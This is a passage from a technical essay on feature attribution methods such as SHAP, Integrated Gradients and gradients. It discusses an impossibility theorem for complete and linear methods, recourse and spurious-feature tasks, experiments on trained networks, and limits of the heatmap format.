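ReLU networks can represent such models easily, because each unit adds one bend. The falling model in the example is

$$f_{\text{down}}(t)=\tfrac97 t-\tfrac{16}{7}\max(0,\,t-0.7).$$

The straight part needs two more units, because $t=\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)$. Three hidden units are therefore enough. This shows that a network can compute the function, but not whether training tends to produce such a network.

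The theorem need not apply to a model class without such bends. If the user knows that the model is a straight line, $f(t)=a+bt$, the score is $b$ times the distance from the baseline, and dividing by that distance gives the slope. If the user knows only that the output either rises all the way or falls all the way from the baseline to the image, the sign of the score still gives the direction, after accounting for which side of the baseline the pixel is on.

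### The proof

For a model of one pixel, completeness gives

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

Choose any piecewise linear behaviour $g$ for the window and extend its outermost segments in straight lines beyond it. Then add a multiple of a function that is zero inside the window and grows outside it:

$$f_c(t)=g(t)+c\,b(t),\qquad b(t)=\max\big(0,\,|t-x|-\delta\big).$$

Inside the window $f_c$ equals $g$ whatever the value of $c$, so changing $c$ leaves the behaviour near $x$ alone. The score does change with $c$:

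$$\phi(c)=g(x)-\mathbb{E}g(X)-c\,\mathbb{E}b(X).$$

The baseline has weight outside the window, so $\mathbb{E}b(X)$ is positive. To obtain any desired score $s$, take

$$c=\frac{g(x)-\mathbb{E}g(X)-s}{\mathbb{E}b(X)}.$$

In the example, $g(t)=1.6-t$, $b(0)=0.7$ and $s=0.8$, which gives $c=(0.8-1.6-0.8)/0.7=-16/7$. Between the baseline and the image, this is exactly the falling model.

By linearity, the construction also works for sums of one-pixel functions, with each pixel keeping its own function's score. So if the baseline has weight outside a pixel's window, that pixel can have any local behaviour together with any score, independently of the other pixels. For example, if two pixels are both at 0.8 and each gets either the rising or the falling function, all four possible sums output 1.6 on the image and 0 on the baseline, and all have the map $(0.8,0.8)$. For a 32-by-32-pixel image,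 $2^{1024}$ such combinations share one map. The user therefore learns no more about a pixel from the whole map than from that pixel's own score.

To finish, choose a model $f_0$ that satisfies the null hypothesis and a model $f_1$ that satisfies the alternative, and adjust both until they have the same map $s$. The test must treat them alike, so

$$\text{Spec}(h)+\text{Sens}(h)\le\big[1-h(s)\big]+h(s)=1.$$

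The construction works for every map and every pair of local behaviours, so the theorem does not depend on one unusual pair of models. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for each model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong.

### Recourse

In recourse, the user wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to get the desired change in the output. As in the example, the two hypotheses are that the output rises or falls with the feature near $x$. The theorem therefore applies, and no rule for reading complete and linear scores is guaranteed to find the right direction more reliably than a coin flip.

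People may act on such scores and end up worse off. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) studies people who change their own data after receiving an explanation, with car insurance as the running example. A customer wants a lower premium and can change something about the car or the way she drives. Suppose that the premium follows the falling model above and that her feature stands at 0.8. Its score is 0.8, so she lowers the feature slightly, to 0.75, and her premium rises from 0.8 to 0.85. The score was correct, because her premium was 0.8 higher than the baseline premium, but it did not predict the effect of a small change.

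A larger change can hurt her even when it lowers the premium. She might reason that a score of 0.8 over a distance of 0.8 means a saving of 1 per unit, so lowering the feature to 0.5 should save 0.3. It actually saves about 0.16, so she ends up worse off if the change takes effort she values at 0.2.

Vo and colleagues prove a condition that rules out such losses only if it holds for every change that would really lower the premium. If $g$ is the insurer's model, $\hat f$ the simplified model that the customer infers from the explanation, $x$ her present data and $x'$ the changed data, then

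$$\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\le g(x)-g(x')\qquad\text{whenever } g(x')<g(x).$$

The saving a customer expects from the explanation must not exceed the real saving. Without this condition, there is always some pattern of costs for which a customer would lose by following the explanation. The paper lists SHAP and LIME among the methods that do not guarantee it. However, the analysis depends on an assumption about how people turn an explanation into an expected saving, and the paper notes that reactions to SHAP scores are hard to model because the scores contain no recommended action.

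They also give an example in which the slope of the model stays at −8 while the sign of the Shapley value changes with the baseline distribution. This can happen even when the model is a straight line. For $f(t)=-8t$ at $t=0.8$, a baseline with an average of 0.5 gives a Shapley value of −2.4 and one with an average of 0.9 gives +0.8, though raising the feature lowers the output in both cases. A user who knows the baseline can correct for this if they also know that the model is a straight line, but not if the model may be curved.

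### Spurious features

To find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the user has to distinguish a model that ignores the feature from one that responds to it. The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\; f(x_{j\to t})=f(x)\ \text{ for all } |t-x_j|\le\delta,$$

$$H_1:\; |f(x_{j\to t})-f(x)|\ge\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } |t-x_j|\le\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change that the user cares about.

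This definition corrects the one printed in the paper, which bounds the model's output instead of the change in that output. Read literally, the printed version would count a model that always outputs 5 as relying on every feature. In a shorter presentation of the work, Bilodeau and colleagues describe the task as deciding whether the model is constant in the feature, which agrees with the corrected version.

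The correction also affects the proof. The original argument uses a constant output of $\varepsilon$ as its example of a model that relies on the feature, but a constant output does not change when the feature does. A sloping line works instead:

$$g_1(t)=\frac{\varepsilon\,(t-x_j)}{\delta}.$$

This function is 0 at $x_j$ and reaches $\pm\varepsilon$ at the edges of the window, so it satisfies $H_1$. The constant function $g_0(t)=0$ satisfies $H_0$. Both are piecewise linear, so the construction in the proof can give them the same score, and the theorem still covers the task.

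A pixel can score zero however strongly the model relies on it. In the one-pixel example, setting $\varepsilon=0.3$ and adding 0.8 to the sloping line makes the output rise from 0.5 to 1.1 as the pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.9. If the model's output curve bends outside the window so that the output on the baseline is 0.8, the pixel scores 0, as it would in a model that always outputs 0.8.

Adding up the scores of all the pixels a watermark covers, as users often do, doesn't help either. The construction sets each pixel's score separately, so it can give the area any total, whether or not the model responds to those pixels.

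A nonzero score from an exact calculation of SHAP or Integrated Gradients does prove that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, because both methods give 0 to a feature that never affects the output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of irrelevance. A feature is globally irrelevant if the output never depends on it, locally irrelevant if the output does not depend on it anywhere in some neighbourhood of the input, and pointwise irrelevant if the output's slope with respect to it is zero at the input. For smooth models, global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but neither implication works in reverse.

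In the flat model with a score of 0.8, the pixel is locally irrelevant but not globally irrelevant, because the model's output rises from 0 on the way to the window. A high score on a watermark therefore shows that its pixels matter to the model somewhere, but doesn't show whether they matter on images like this X-ray. A score of zero does not establish any of the three kinds of irrelevance.

### Why the gradient can succeed

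The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. In the table above, the gradient is 1 for the rising model, −1 for the falling model and 0 for the flat one, whatever the baseline output is. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can identify the model's behaviour when the changes in question are small enough.

How small depends on how sharply the model bends. The published statement uses one radius for a whole class of models, although its proof chooses a different radius for each. A common radius needs a common limit on curvature. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then for a change of size $r$ in one pixel

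$$|f(x_{j\to x_j+r})-f(x)-r\,\partial_j f(x)|\le\tfrac12 M r^2.$$

When the gradient is zero, the output can change by at most $\tfrac12M\delta^2$ within the window. With $M=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, that limit is 0.025, so a zero gradient would rule out a change of 0.3, but a zero score from a complete and linear method cannot. When the gradient is not zero, its sign correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for every change to input $j$ smaller than $2|\partial_jf(x)|/M$.

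A smooth version of the falling model shows the contrast. The parabola

$$f(t)=3t-2.5t^2$$

has no kinks and a second derivative of −5. It outputs 0 on the baseline and 0.8 at $t=0.8$, so it too scores 0.8. Its slope at 0.8 is −1, and its output falls throughout the window. The gradient therefore separates it from the rising model, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not. Making the window smaller makes the gradient more reliable, but it does nothing for a score that compares the image with a baseline of 0.

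The same parabola shows where the gradient fails. Lowering the pixel from 0.8 raises the output at first, as the negative slope predicts, but the output returns to 0.8 when the pixel reaches 0.4 and is lower for pixel values below that. The guarantee ends at exactly this distance from the starting value, since $2\times1/5=0.4$. If the model can bend more sharply, the gradient can also fail within the original window. The function $0.8+30(t-0.8)^2$ has a slope of zero at 0.8, yet its output is 0.3 higher at both edges of the window.

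A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a change on the output if the change stays within one piece. At a boundary between pieces, the gradient may be undefined. In a deep network with many pixels, the nearest boundary can be very close, and recolouring an object or removing a watermark is rarely a small change.

The gradient's success also limits the original case for Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the gradient gives a score of zero to a feature whose effect has levelled off. Zero is the wrong answer to how the output came to be higher than on the baseline, but it correctly describes what a small change would do. A high score from Integrated Gradients would mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a small change.

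### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are each the lowest value over all models in a set, so one failure can ruin either. A rule that was right about 999 models out of 1,000 would still have a sensitivity of 0 if the remaining model belonged to the alternative and the rule was certain to get it wrong. The theorem therefore shows that the user has no guarantee, but it doesn't give an error rate. Its bent models may be common or rare among trained networks, a question Bilodeau and colleagues address separately with a result about averages and with experiments.

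A mathematical reason for optimism is that complete and linear scores do contain local information when a model is nearly straight. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, assume completeness, linearity in the stronger form used by Sundararajan and colleagues, and a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. For smooth models, they show that any such method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For one pixel and a baseline $x'$, this is

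$$\phi=f'(x)\,(x-x')-\tfrac12 f''(\xi)\,(x-x')^2,$$

where $\xi$ is some point between the baseline and the input. In the example $x-x'$ is 0.8, so a curvature of at most 1 limits the remainder to 0.32, and any score above 0.32 proves that the output rises with the pixel at that point. The parabola has a curvature of 5, which allows a remainder of 1.6, enough to turn a contribution of −0.8 into a score of +0.8.

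This does not contradict the theorem, because a limit on curvature excludes the models that the proof needs. It is also hard to use on images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder by

$$\tfrac12\,L\,d\,M,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the largest curvature in any direction, and $L$ limits how far the scores can move when the model changes slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the bound is useful only if $M$ is tiny. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. But the closer the smoothed network comes to the original, the larger $M$ becomes at the kinks, so the bound says little about how far real scores depart from the gradient. They also cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients and similar methods behaved much like the gradient times the input on deep ReLU networks.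 If that holds for a given network, its scores carry some of the gradient's information about small changes, along with the gradient's weaknesses.

The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, so it implies nothing about Grad-CAM or LIME. Occlusion is not complete when pixels interact, but the models used in the proof still make single-pixel occlusion fail if the blank value lies outside the window. Those models are sums of one-pixel functions, so blanking out pixel $j$ lowers the output by $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$, which is exactly the score that the proof uses.

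The theorem also does not imply that every map is wrong. In the one-pixel example, every score exactly equals the amount the output would fall if the pixel returned to its baseline value. If pixels do not interact, a map with a black baseline correctly shows how the output would change if a bright pixel turned black. If they do interact, even that score can be wrong, as it was for AND.

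## Do trained networks behave as the theorem says?

The proof relies on models constructed so that their output curves have the shapes it needs. Training may rarely or never produce such models, in which case the theorem would have little relevance to the networks people actually explain.

You et al., who proved the result about deletion errors, play down the theorem on related grounds. They summarise it as a claim about very complex models, made of many straight pieces, and argue that their own examples are more worrying because the functions are simple. But the theorem doesn't need complexity, since the falling model above has only one bend. Its importance in practice depends on how often training produces a bend that makes a pixel's score differ from its local effect.

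### An average over random polynomials

In their Proposition 3.10, Bilodeau and colleagues consider randomly drawn models of one feature,

$$f_a(x)=ax^n-x,$$

where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. Completeness fixes the score, so the two quantities to compare are

$$\phi=a\big(x^n-\mathbb{E}X^n\big)-\big(x-\mathbb{E}X\big),\qquad f_a'(x)=nax^{n-1}-1.$$

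Take $n=2$, an input of $x=1$, and a baseline that equals −1 a quarter of the time, 0 half of the time and 1 the remaining quarter. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is ½, which gives

$$\phi=\tfrac12a-1,\qquad f_a'(1)=2a-1.$$

The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds ½, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2. The two have opposite signs when $a$ is between these values, which happens with probability about 0.286. With $a=1$, for example, the model outputs 0 on the input and ½ on average on the baseline, so the score is −½, even though raising the feature slightly would raise the output.

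The proof in the appendix drops the term for the baseline's mean, so it needs a baseline with a mean of 0, which the proposition does not state. A baseline that is 0 or 1 with equal probability also has a mean square of ½, but its mean is ½. The score then becomes $(a-1)/2$, the signs disagree only for $a$ between ½ and 1, and the probability drops to about 0.15, well below a quarter. This is more a gap in the statement than a refutation, because with the same baseline and $n=5$ the probability is back up to 0.26. People also often rescale their inputs to have a mean of 0 over the training set, and a baseline drawn from that set then meets the condition.

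Reading the sign of the score has an error rate of 0.286, barely better than ignoring the score and always answering "the output falls". The slope is negative for about 69% of the models, so that answer would be wrong 31% of the time. With the 0/1 baseline, reading the sign would be a large improvement.

The example is also limited as evidence about what scores contain. When the mean is 0, the slope is positive exactly when the score is above −¾. A user who knew that the model had this form could always tell whether the slope was positive by moving the cut-off from 0 to −¾. The proposition therefore shows that one natural way of reading scores often fails in a family of models that nobody trains. A better test would use real networks and more than one cut-off.

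### Ten networks for each of eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on wine quality, and three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from scratch and examined 20 test examples.

They found the true answers by changing one feature of an example, keeping the others fixed, and observing the network's output. For recourse, they checked whether the output rose or fell, and for spurious features, whether it varied. On images, they treated each pixel as a feature, sampled ten pixels per image, and changed each by up to a tenth of its range.

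They then turned each method's scores into answers using 40 different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.2 in the recourse task, for example, the user predicts that the output will rise whenever the score is above 0.2. Suppose the output rises in 100 cases and falls in another 100. If 60 cases in each group have scores above the threshold, the user correctly identifies 60% of the rising cases and 40% of the falling ones. These rates add up to 100%, as they would if the user guessed by flipping a weighted coin, so the threshold lies on the chance line. If only 30 of the falling cases have scores above the threshold, the rates are 60% and 70%, and the user does better than chance. Plotting the pair of rates for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which bends away from the chance line if the score is useful.

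These rates are averages over the cases tested, whereas the theorem takes the worst case over all models, so the experiment is a fair reply to the objection about awkward models. Varying the threshold also covers the possibility, seen in the polynomials, that zero is the wrong cut-off. However, a threshold uses only the feature's own score. The rest of the map cannot help in the theorem's constructed models, but in trained networks the scores of neighbouring pixels might contain information that this test misses.

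SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance. In a poster about the work, Bilodeau and colleagues add that the tests were also no more accurate than guessing. Accuracy can mislead here because the answers are not evenly split. If a network's output is flat for 80% of the features, someone who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time without looking at a score.

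The tabular results are the strongest empirical support for the theorem. Where gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME beat chance, the networks' local behaviour was regular enough for some scores to reveal it, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly failed to do so. One would expect this from the theory, since the theorem does not cover gradients or LIME. The results are plotted as curves, so readers have to judge the size of the advantage by eye.

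### What a test of single pixels leaves out

The image results are harder to interpret. The gradient directly measures the effect of a small change, but it was also near chance, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain why SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed on these images. Changing one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph by a tenth of its range may move the output so little that small kinks in the network determine whether it rises or falls. Or the change may be too large for the slope at the starting point to predict its effect. The curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

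The test also put SHAP at a disadvantage. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images, so the researchers approximated them by blocking out groups of pixels. A pixel's score then partly reflects the other pixels in its group, which may affect the output differently.

Black pixels are another difficulty. They make up most of an MNIST picture, and Integrated Gradients always scores them 0 against a black baseline. A corner pixel that is black in every training picture also scores 0 against a baseline drawn from the training set. No threshold can distinguish flat from varying for such pixels, but this is little evidence about whether the scores of bright pixels are informative.

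When people see that the dog is highlighted in a map, they are combining thousands of scores, which could reveal information that is hard to detect in any one of them. Suppose that each score in a region of 101 pixels gives the right direction 55% of the time, which would look close to chance on a ROC curve. If all these pixels push the output the same way and the scores' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. Neither condition is likely to hold fully in a real network, where neighbouring scores tend to be wrong together, but the example shows why a weak result for pixels doesn't rule out a stronger one for regions.

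The experiment also tests a much smaller change than most readers have in mind. It brightens one pixel slightly, whereas someone who sees a highlighted dog usually wonders what would happen without the dog, or with a different one. The experiment is good evidence against using a pixel's score to predict the effect of adjusting that pixel, but much weaker evidence about whether a highlighted region matters, especially in networks larger than the small ones tested.

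### Regions in larger vision models

No one appears to have published a rebuttal or direct replication of these experiments. Several groups have tested attribution maps on larger networks, with patches or groups of pixels as the features, but they studied the effect of deleting a region, which is a different question.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) ran the most careful of these tests in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, comparing 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. They divided each image into patches, blanked out one patch at a time and recorded how far the logit for the correct class dropped. They then summed the attribution scores within each patch and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops. A correlation of 1 means that the attribution map ranks the patches correctly, and 0 means that its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

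A network may react to a blank square because it has never seen one, rather than because the square hides something important. To reduce this problem, Hesse and colleagues first trained each network further on images, blanking out one random patch in half of them. Blanking the most damaging patch lowered the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 41.9%. After the extra training, it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to account for part of the original drop, although the extra training may also have taught the network to manage with less of the picture. Even after this training, blanking one patch had a large effect on the answer, so the effect of a patch is much easier to detect than that of a single pixel.

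They report that Integrated Gradients can do better than Grad-CAM, its relatives, and methods that alter the image. Signed scores often did better than magnitudes. This makes sense for deletion, because if the pixels in a patch don't interact, the effect of removing them matches the sum of their signed scores. For a patch with scores of +3 and −3, that sum is 0, while the total magnitude is 6. The methods ranked similarly when the images were divided into 64 patches instead of 16.

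This result is more favorable to attribution than the single-pixel experiment. It is compatible with the theorem, which concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. A map can correctly rank patches by the effect of deleting them without showing whether slightly brightening one would raise or lower the output.

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* contains another favourable result.

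In this 2025 paper, the researchers scored patches with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the network's outputs on partly masked copies of the image. They used 500 masked copies. They then removed patches in order of their scores, or kept only the highest-scoring ones, and measured the effect on the predicted probability. Random scores came last on all four measures for every target task, so patch-level SHAP scores carry information about what removing patches does. But Kernel SHAP also computes its scores from masked copies, so it should do better on this kind of question than on others.

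Other tests have been less favourable. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, on three vision transformers and three image datasets. They sorted each image's pixels by score, split them into equal groups and replaced one group at a time with the image's average value. For each pair of groups, replacing the one with the higher total score should reduce the network's confidence more. They added the difference between the two scores to the method's total if it did, and subtracted it if it didn't. They then divided the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a coefficient between −1 and 1.

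For example, suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers the network's confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so the difference between their scores, 2, is subtracted. The other two pairs are in the right order, so their differences, 4 and 2, are added. The coefficient is $(4+2-2)/8=0.5$.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the methods did poorly on this measure, and that widely used measures did not distinguish some advanced methods from random scores. Those measures delete pixels cumulatively, so they remove the lowest-scoring tenth of the image only after everything else and never show its separate effect. The new coefficient had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.22 with the existing measures, whose average correlation with one another was 0.48. It groups pixels with similar scores, which may be scattered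 across the image, so the groups aren't quite the regions a person would see either.

A measure may also fail to separate a method from random scores because the measure itself is flawed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that random masks can change a network's prediction even when they leave most of the picture visible. If any damage to the image changes the prediction, a good map and a random one will look equally effective. The paper's test fills the deleted areas with generated content and separates the methods from random maps more reliably.

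None of these studies repeats the recourse or spurious-feature task with regions, so the evidence on large vision models is mostly about deletion. A researcher could run these tasks on regions by slightly brightening or recolouring each patch, recording whether the logit rises or falls, and comparing the result with the patch's summed score.

### Simple models and later theory

If bends and interactions cause the trouble, users might check a model for them in advance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests training a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, the paper argues, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. On a bird-classification task the additive model was much less accurate, which suggests that SHAP may be unreliable on photographs.

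This is a sensible check for interactions, but the theorem's problem still applies to models that pass it. The rising and falling one-pixel models are additive, and both get a score of 0.8. Two models can also be equally accurate while responding differently to small changes in the same input.

Explanations can fail to offer recourse even when a model's output only rises or only falls with each feature. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined people denied credit by a logistic regression, which is such a model. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, 41.0% of those denied could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature, but only 22.7% of SHAP explanations included such a feature. A version of SHAP adapted to the changes people can make raised this to 29.7%. The standard explanations highlighted features such as the average age of a person's credit accounts,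 which nobody can alter at will. This is a serious practical failing, but its cause differs from the one in the theorem, so poor recourse results don't automatically confirm the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a problem that arises when people retrain a model. If features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on them to different degrees, and then no single ranking can be faithful to all of the models. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this could well affect image classifiers. However, it would not explain the results of Bilodeau's group, who compared each network's scores with its own behaviour. The paper also wrongly describes their theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both properties.

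Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the broadest theoretical extension in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. The gradient result is consistent with gradients succeeding under small enough changes, because that success depends on a limit to how sharply the model bends, and differentiable functions as a whole have no such limit. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, which require restricting the functions the model could be.

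## Is the limit in the format or in the methods?

The expressiveness argument and the random-guessing theorem are separate results, though discussions of attribution maps often treat them as one. The expressiveness argument applies to every method, including Grad-CAM and LIME, but assumes that people read a higher score as "more important". The theorem holds however people read the scores, but it covers only complete and linear methods, and only questions about how the output responds when a feature's value changes.

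### What a single number could encode

If a score can be any real number, the format alone rules out almost nothing. Suppose a model looks at one pixel and computes $f(x)=wx+b$ with $w=0.25$ and $b=0.73$. Alternating the digits of $w$ and $b$ gives the score 0.2753. Anyone who knows this encoding can recover both numbers and predict the output for every pixel value. The same encoding could pack all the weights of a large network into one score. Such a method would still count as an attribution method under Bilodeau and colleagues' definition.

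Real heatmaps have limited precision. A 224-by-224 map with 256 brightness levels holds about 400,000 bits, while a network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million. But a user rarely needs the whole network. Recording whether the output rises or falls with each pixel takes only one bit per pixel, which would fit easily.

The expressiveness argument depends on how the map's numbers are read. Usually they rank places by how much they mattered, so two models that use different properties of the same places, such as colour and shape, can correctly get the same ranking. A different convention could distinguish the models, for example if 1 meant "colour", 2 meant "shape" and 3 meant "both". The map would still have one number per pixel, but the numbers would be labels that don't rank pixels by importance, so it would no longer be an importance map in the ordinary sense.

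*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out that even under the usual convention, it is unclear whether a score of 0 marks an uninformative input. It cites earlier tests in which many methods gave irrelevant inputs positive or widely varying scores.

A method cannot get around the theorem by hiding extra information in the digits of its scores, because completeness and linearity fix every score in a model whose features do not interact.

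### When a shared map matters

Many models share any given map, but this is trivially true of any summary. Countless networks would also give the greyhound photograph a probability of 35%. Sharing does no harm if all the models with the same summary agree on the answer the user wants. Thousands of shopping baskets cost the same, yet the total still tells a customer whether a £20 note will cover it. In general, a map can answer a question $Q$ about the model only if

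$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(g,\mu,x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(f)=Q(g)$$

for all models $f$ and $g$ that the user cannot rule out.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that there are always two different models with the same scores. Their contribution is showing that these models can differ in exactly what the user is asking about.

### The gradient answers a local question

The gradient also gives one number per feature, and it answers some questions successfully, so the format does not cause the theorem's result. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the gradient with complete and linear methods on a single task. A pixel's value may move by up to $\delta$, and the user must decide whether the output can change by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ or by at most half of that. With $\varepsilon=0.4$ and a sufficiently small $\delta$, the slope is at least about 0.4 in size in the first case and at most about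 0.2 in the second, so a cut-off of 0.3 always separates the two cases. The theorem rules out this guarantee for complete and linear methods.

Other single-feature questions can have their own maps. Occlusion already gives the exact effect of blanking out each region. Someone interested in colour could turn the patches green one at a time and plot the resulting changes in output as a heatmap. One score per patch is enough here because each patch has only one change to record.

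The gradient still does not express relations, since it gives AND and the sum $x_1+x_2-1$ the same correct scores. The expressiveness argument therefore applies to a method that the theorem does not cover. Conversely, the theorem applies to models whose only input is a single brightness value, where an explanation cannot miss a relation or confuse brightness with another property.

### How many questions can one map answer?

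For many methods, we can show that the format is limited without assuming any convention for reading the scores. Gradients, occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are all linear in the stronger sense used by Sundararajan and colleagues, meaning that adding two models adds their scores. The answers to many questions about models add in the same way. For example, if $q(f)$ is the amount by which the output falls when two particular patches are blacked out together, then $q(f+g)=q(f)+q(g)$.

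Fix the image and the baseline, and allow any models in a class that is closed under addition and scaling, such as ReLU networks of unlimited size. Linear algebra then leaves two possibilities. The answer may be a fixed weighted sum of the scores,

$$q(f)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\phi_j(f)\quad\text{for every model } f,$$

in which case the user can calculate it from the map. Otherwise, there is a model $h$ whose scores are all zero but for which $q(h)$ is not zero. Adding $h$ to any model then changes the answer without changing the map.

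For two on/off pixels and the input $(1,1)$, an example is

$$h(x_1,x_2)=(1-x_1)(1-x_2).$$

When both pixels are on, the classifier $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ has zero gradient and zero occlusion scores, because changing either pixel alone leaves its output at 0. Adding it to the AND classifier $x_1x_2$ gives the sameness detector, which explains why both methods gave those two classifiers the same map. Switching off both pixels, however, lowers the output of AND by 1 and leaves the output of the sameness detector unchanged.

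So a reader can answer at most $p$ independent questions of this kind from $p$ scores. The format sets that limit, and the method determines which questions can be answered. Completeness takes up one of them, because it requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. An image has far more pairs of pixels than pixels, so no linear method can report the joint effect of every pair in one map. Neither this result nor the theorem gives an error rate for trained networks.

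### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that the limit is in the format. They consider piecewise-linear models, which apply a separate formula $w^\top x+b$ in each region of the input space. A method has "weak dependence" if its map stays the same throughout a region, as the gradient does. They call it "complete" if some rule can recover the model's output from the map and the input, which is a broader condition than the usual sum rule. They state that no attribution method can satisfy both conditions for such models in general.

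They prove this by counting parameters. With $D$ inputs, each linear piece has $D+1$ parameters ($D$ weights and a bias), but the map has only $D$ numbers. They conclude that different pieces must share a map, so no rule could recover the output of both.

However, this does not follow if the scores can use the digit trick. The score 0.2753 stores both $w$ and $b$, stays the same throughout the region and lets a reader calculate the output. The proof therefore needs another assumption, for instance that small changes in the weights and bias produce only small changes in the scores. Any continuous function from $D+1$ free numbers to $D$ numbers gives some different inputs the same result.

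The usual sum rule conflicts with weak dependence without any extra assumption. When the input moves within a region, the output generally changes, so the sum of the scores must change too, but weak dependence requires every score to stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a model whose output is $x_1+3x_2$ when neither input is above 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are. The baseline is $(0,0)$:

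| Input | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is more sensitive to $x_1$, but Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ higher in the first row. The published function jumps to zero elsewhere, so a ReLU network could not compute it exactly. The example still works with a continuous model that adds a function of $x_1$ to a function of $x_2$. The first function has slope 1 up to $x_1 = 1$ and slope 3 after that, while the second has slope 3 up to $x_2 = 1$ and slope 1 after that. SHAP would give the same scores as Integrated Gradients for this model.

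These scores mislead only if the user wants to know about small changes. At $(1.5,1.5)$, $x_2$ did contribute more to the rise from the baseline. The table shows two methods that measure different things, which is weaker evidence against the format than Srinivas and Fleuret suggest.

Their own solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network,

$$f(x)=\nabla_xf(x)^\top x+\nabla_bf(x)^\top b.$$

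For $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the function is flat, so the input contributes 0 and the outer constant contributes 1. These contributions, called "full gradients," satisfy both conditions but require an extra number for every bias. Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into an ordinary heatmap, FullGrad, but acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to satisfy the conditions. The best way to combine the full gradients depends on the test. Discarding signs worked well in a test that removed pixels from photographs, but keeping signs worked better in one that turned a handwritten 8 into a 3.

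### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, found a conflict that involves neither completeness nor linearity. They treat the scores as an arrow showing how to change the input. Suppose a user can move the input by at most $\delta$ and wants to reach a utility of at least $\tau$. A method is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever this is possible,

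$$\varphi_f(x)=\alpha(y-x)\quad\text{with }\alpha>0,\ \|y-x\|\le\delta\ \text{and}\ u_f(x,y)\ge\tau.$$

Here $y$ is an input the user can reach, and $u_f(x,y)$ is the utility of changing $x$ to $y$. The arrow can have any length but must point towards a successful change. A method is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical users get nearly identical advice. Under mild conditions on the utility, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

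Their running example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The model is an automated check that measures contrast as $f(x)=x^2$, where $x$ is the average brightness of the person minus that of the background. Suppose the user can change $x$ by up to 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.5. Lowering $x$ by 1 changes the output by $1-2x$, which is enough when $x\le0.25$. Raising it by 1 changes the output by $1+2x$, which is enough when $x\ge-0.25$.

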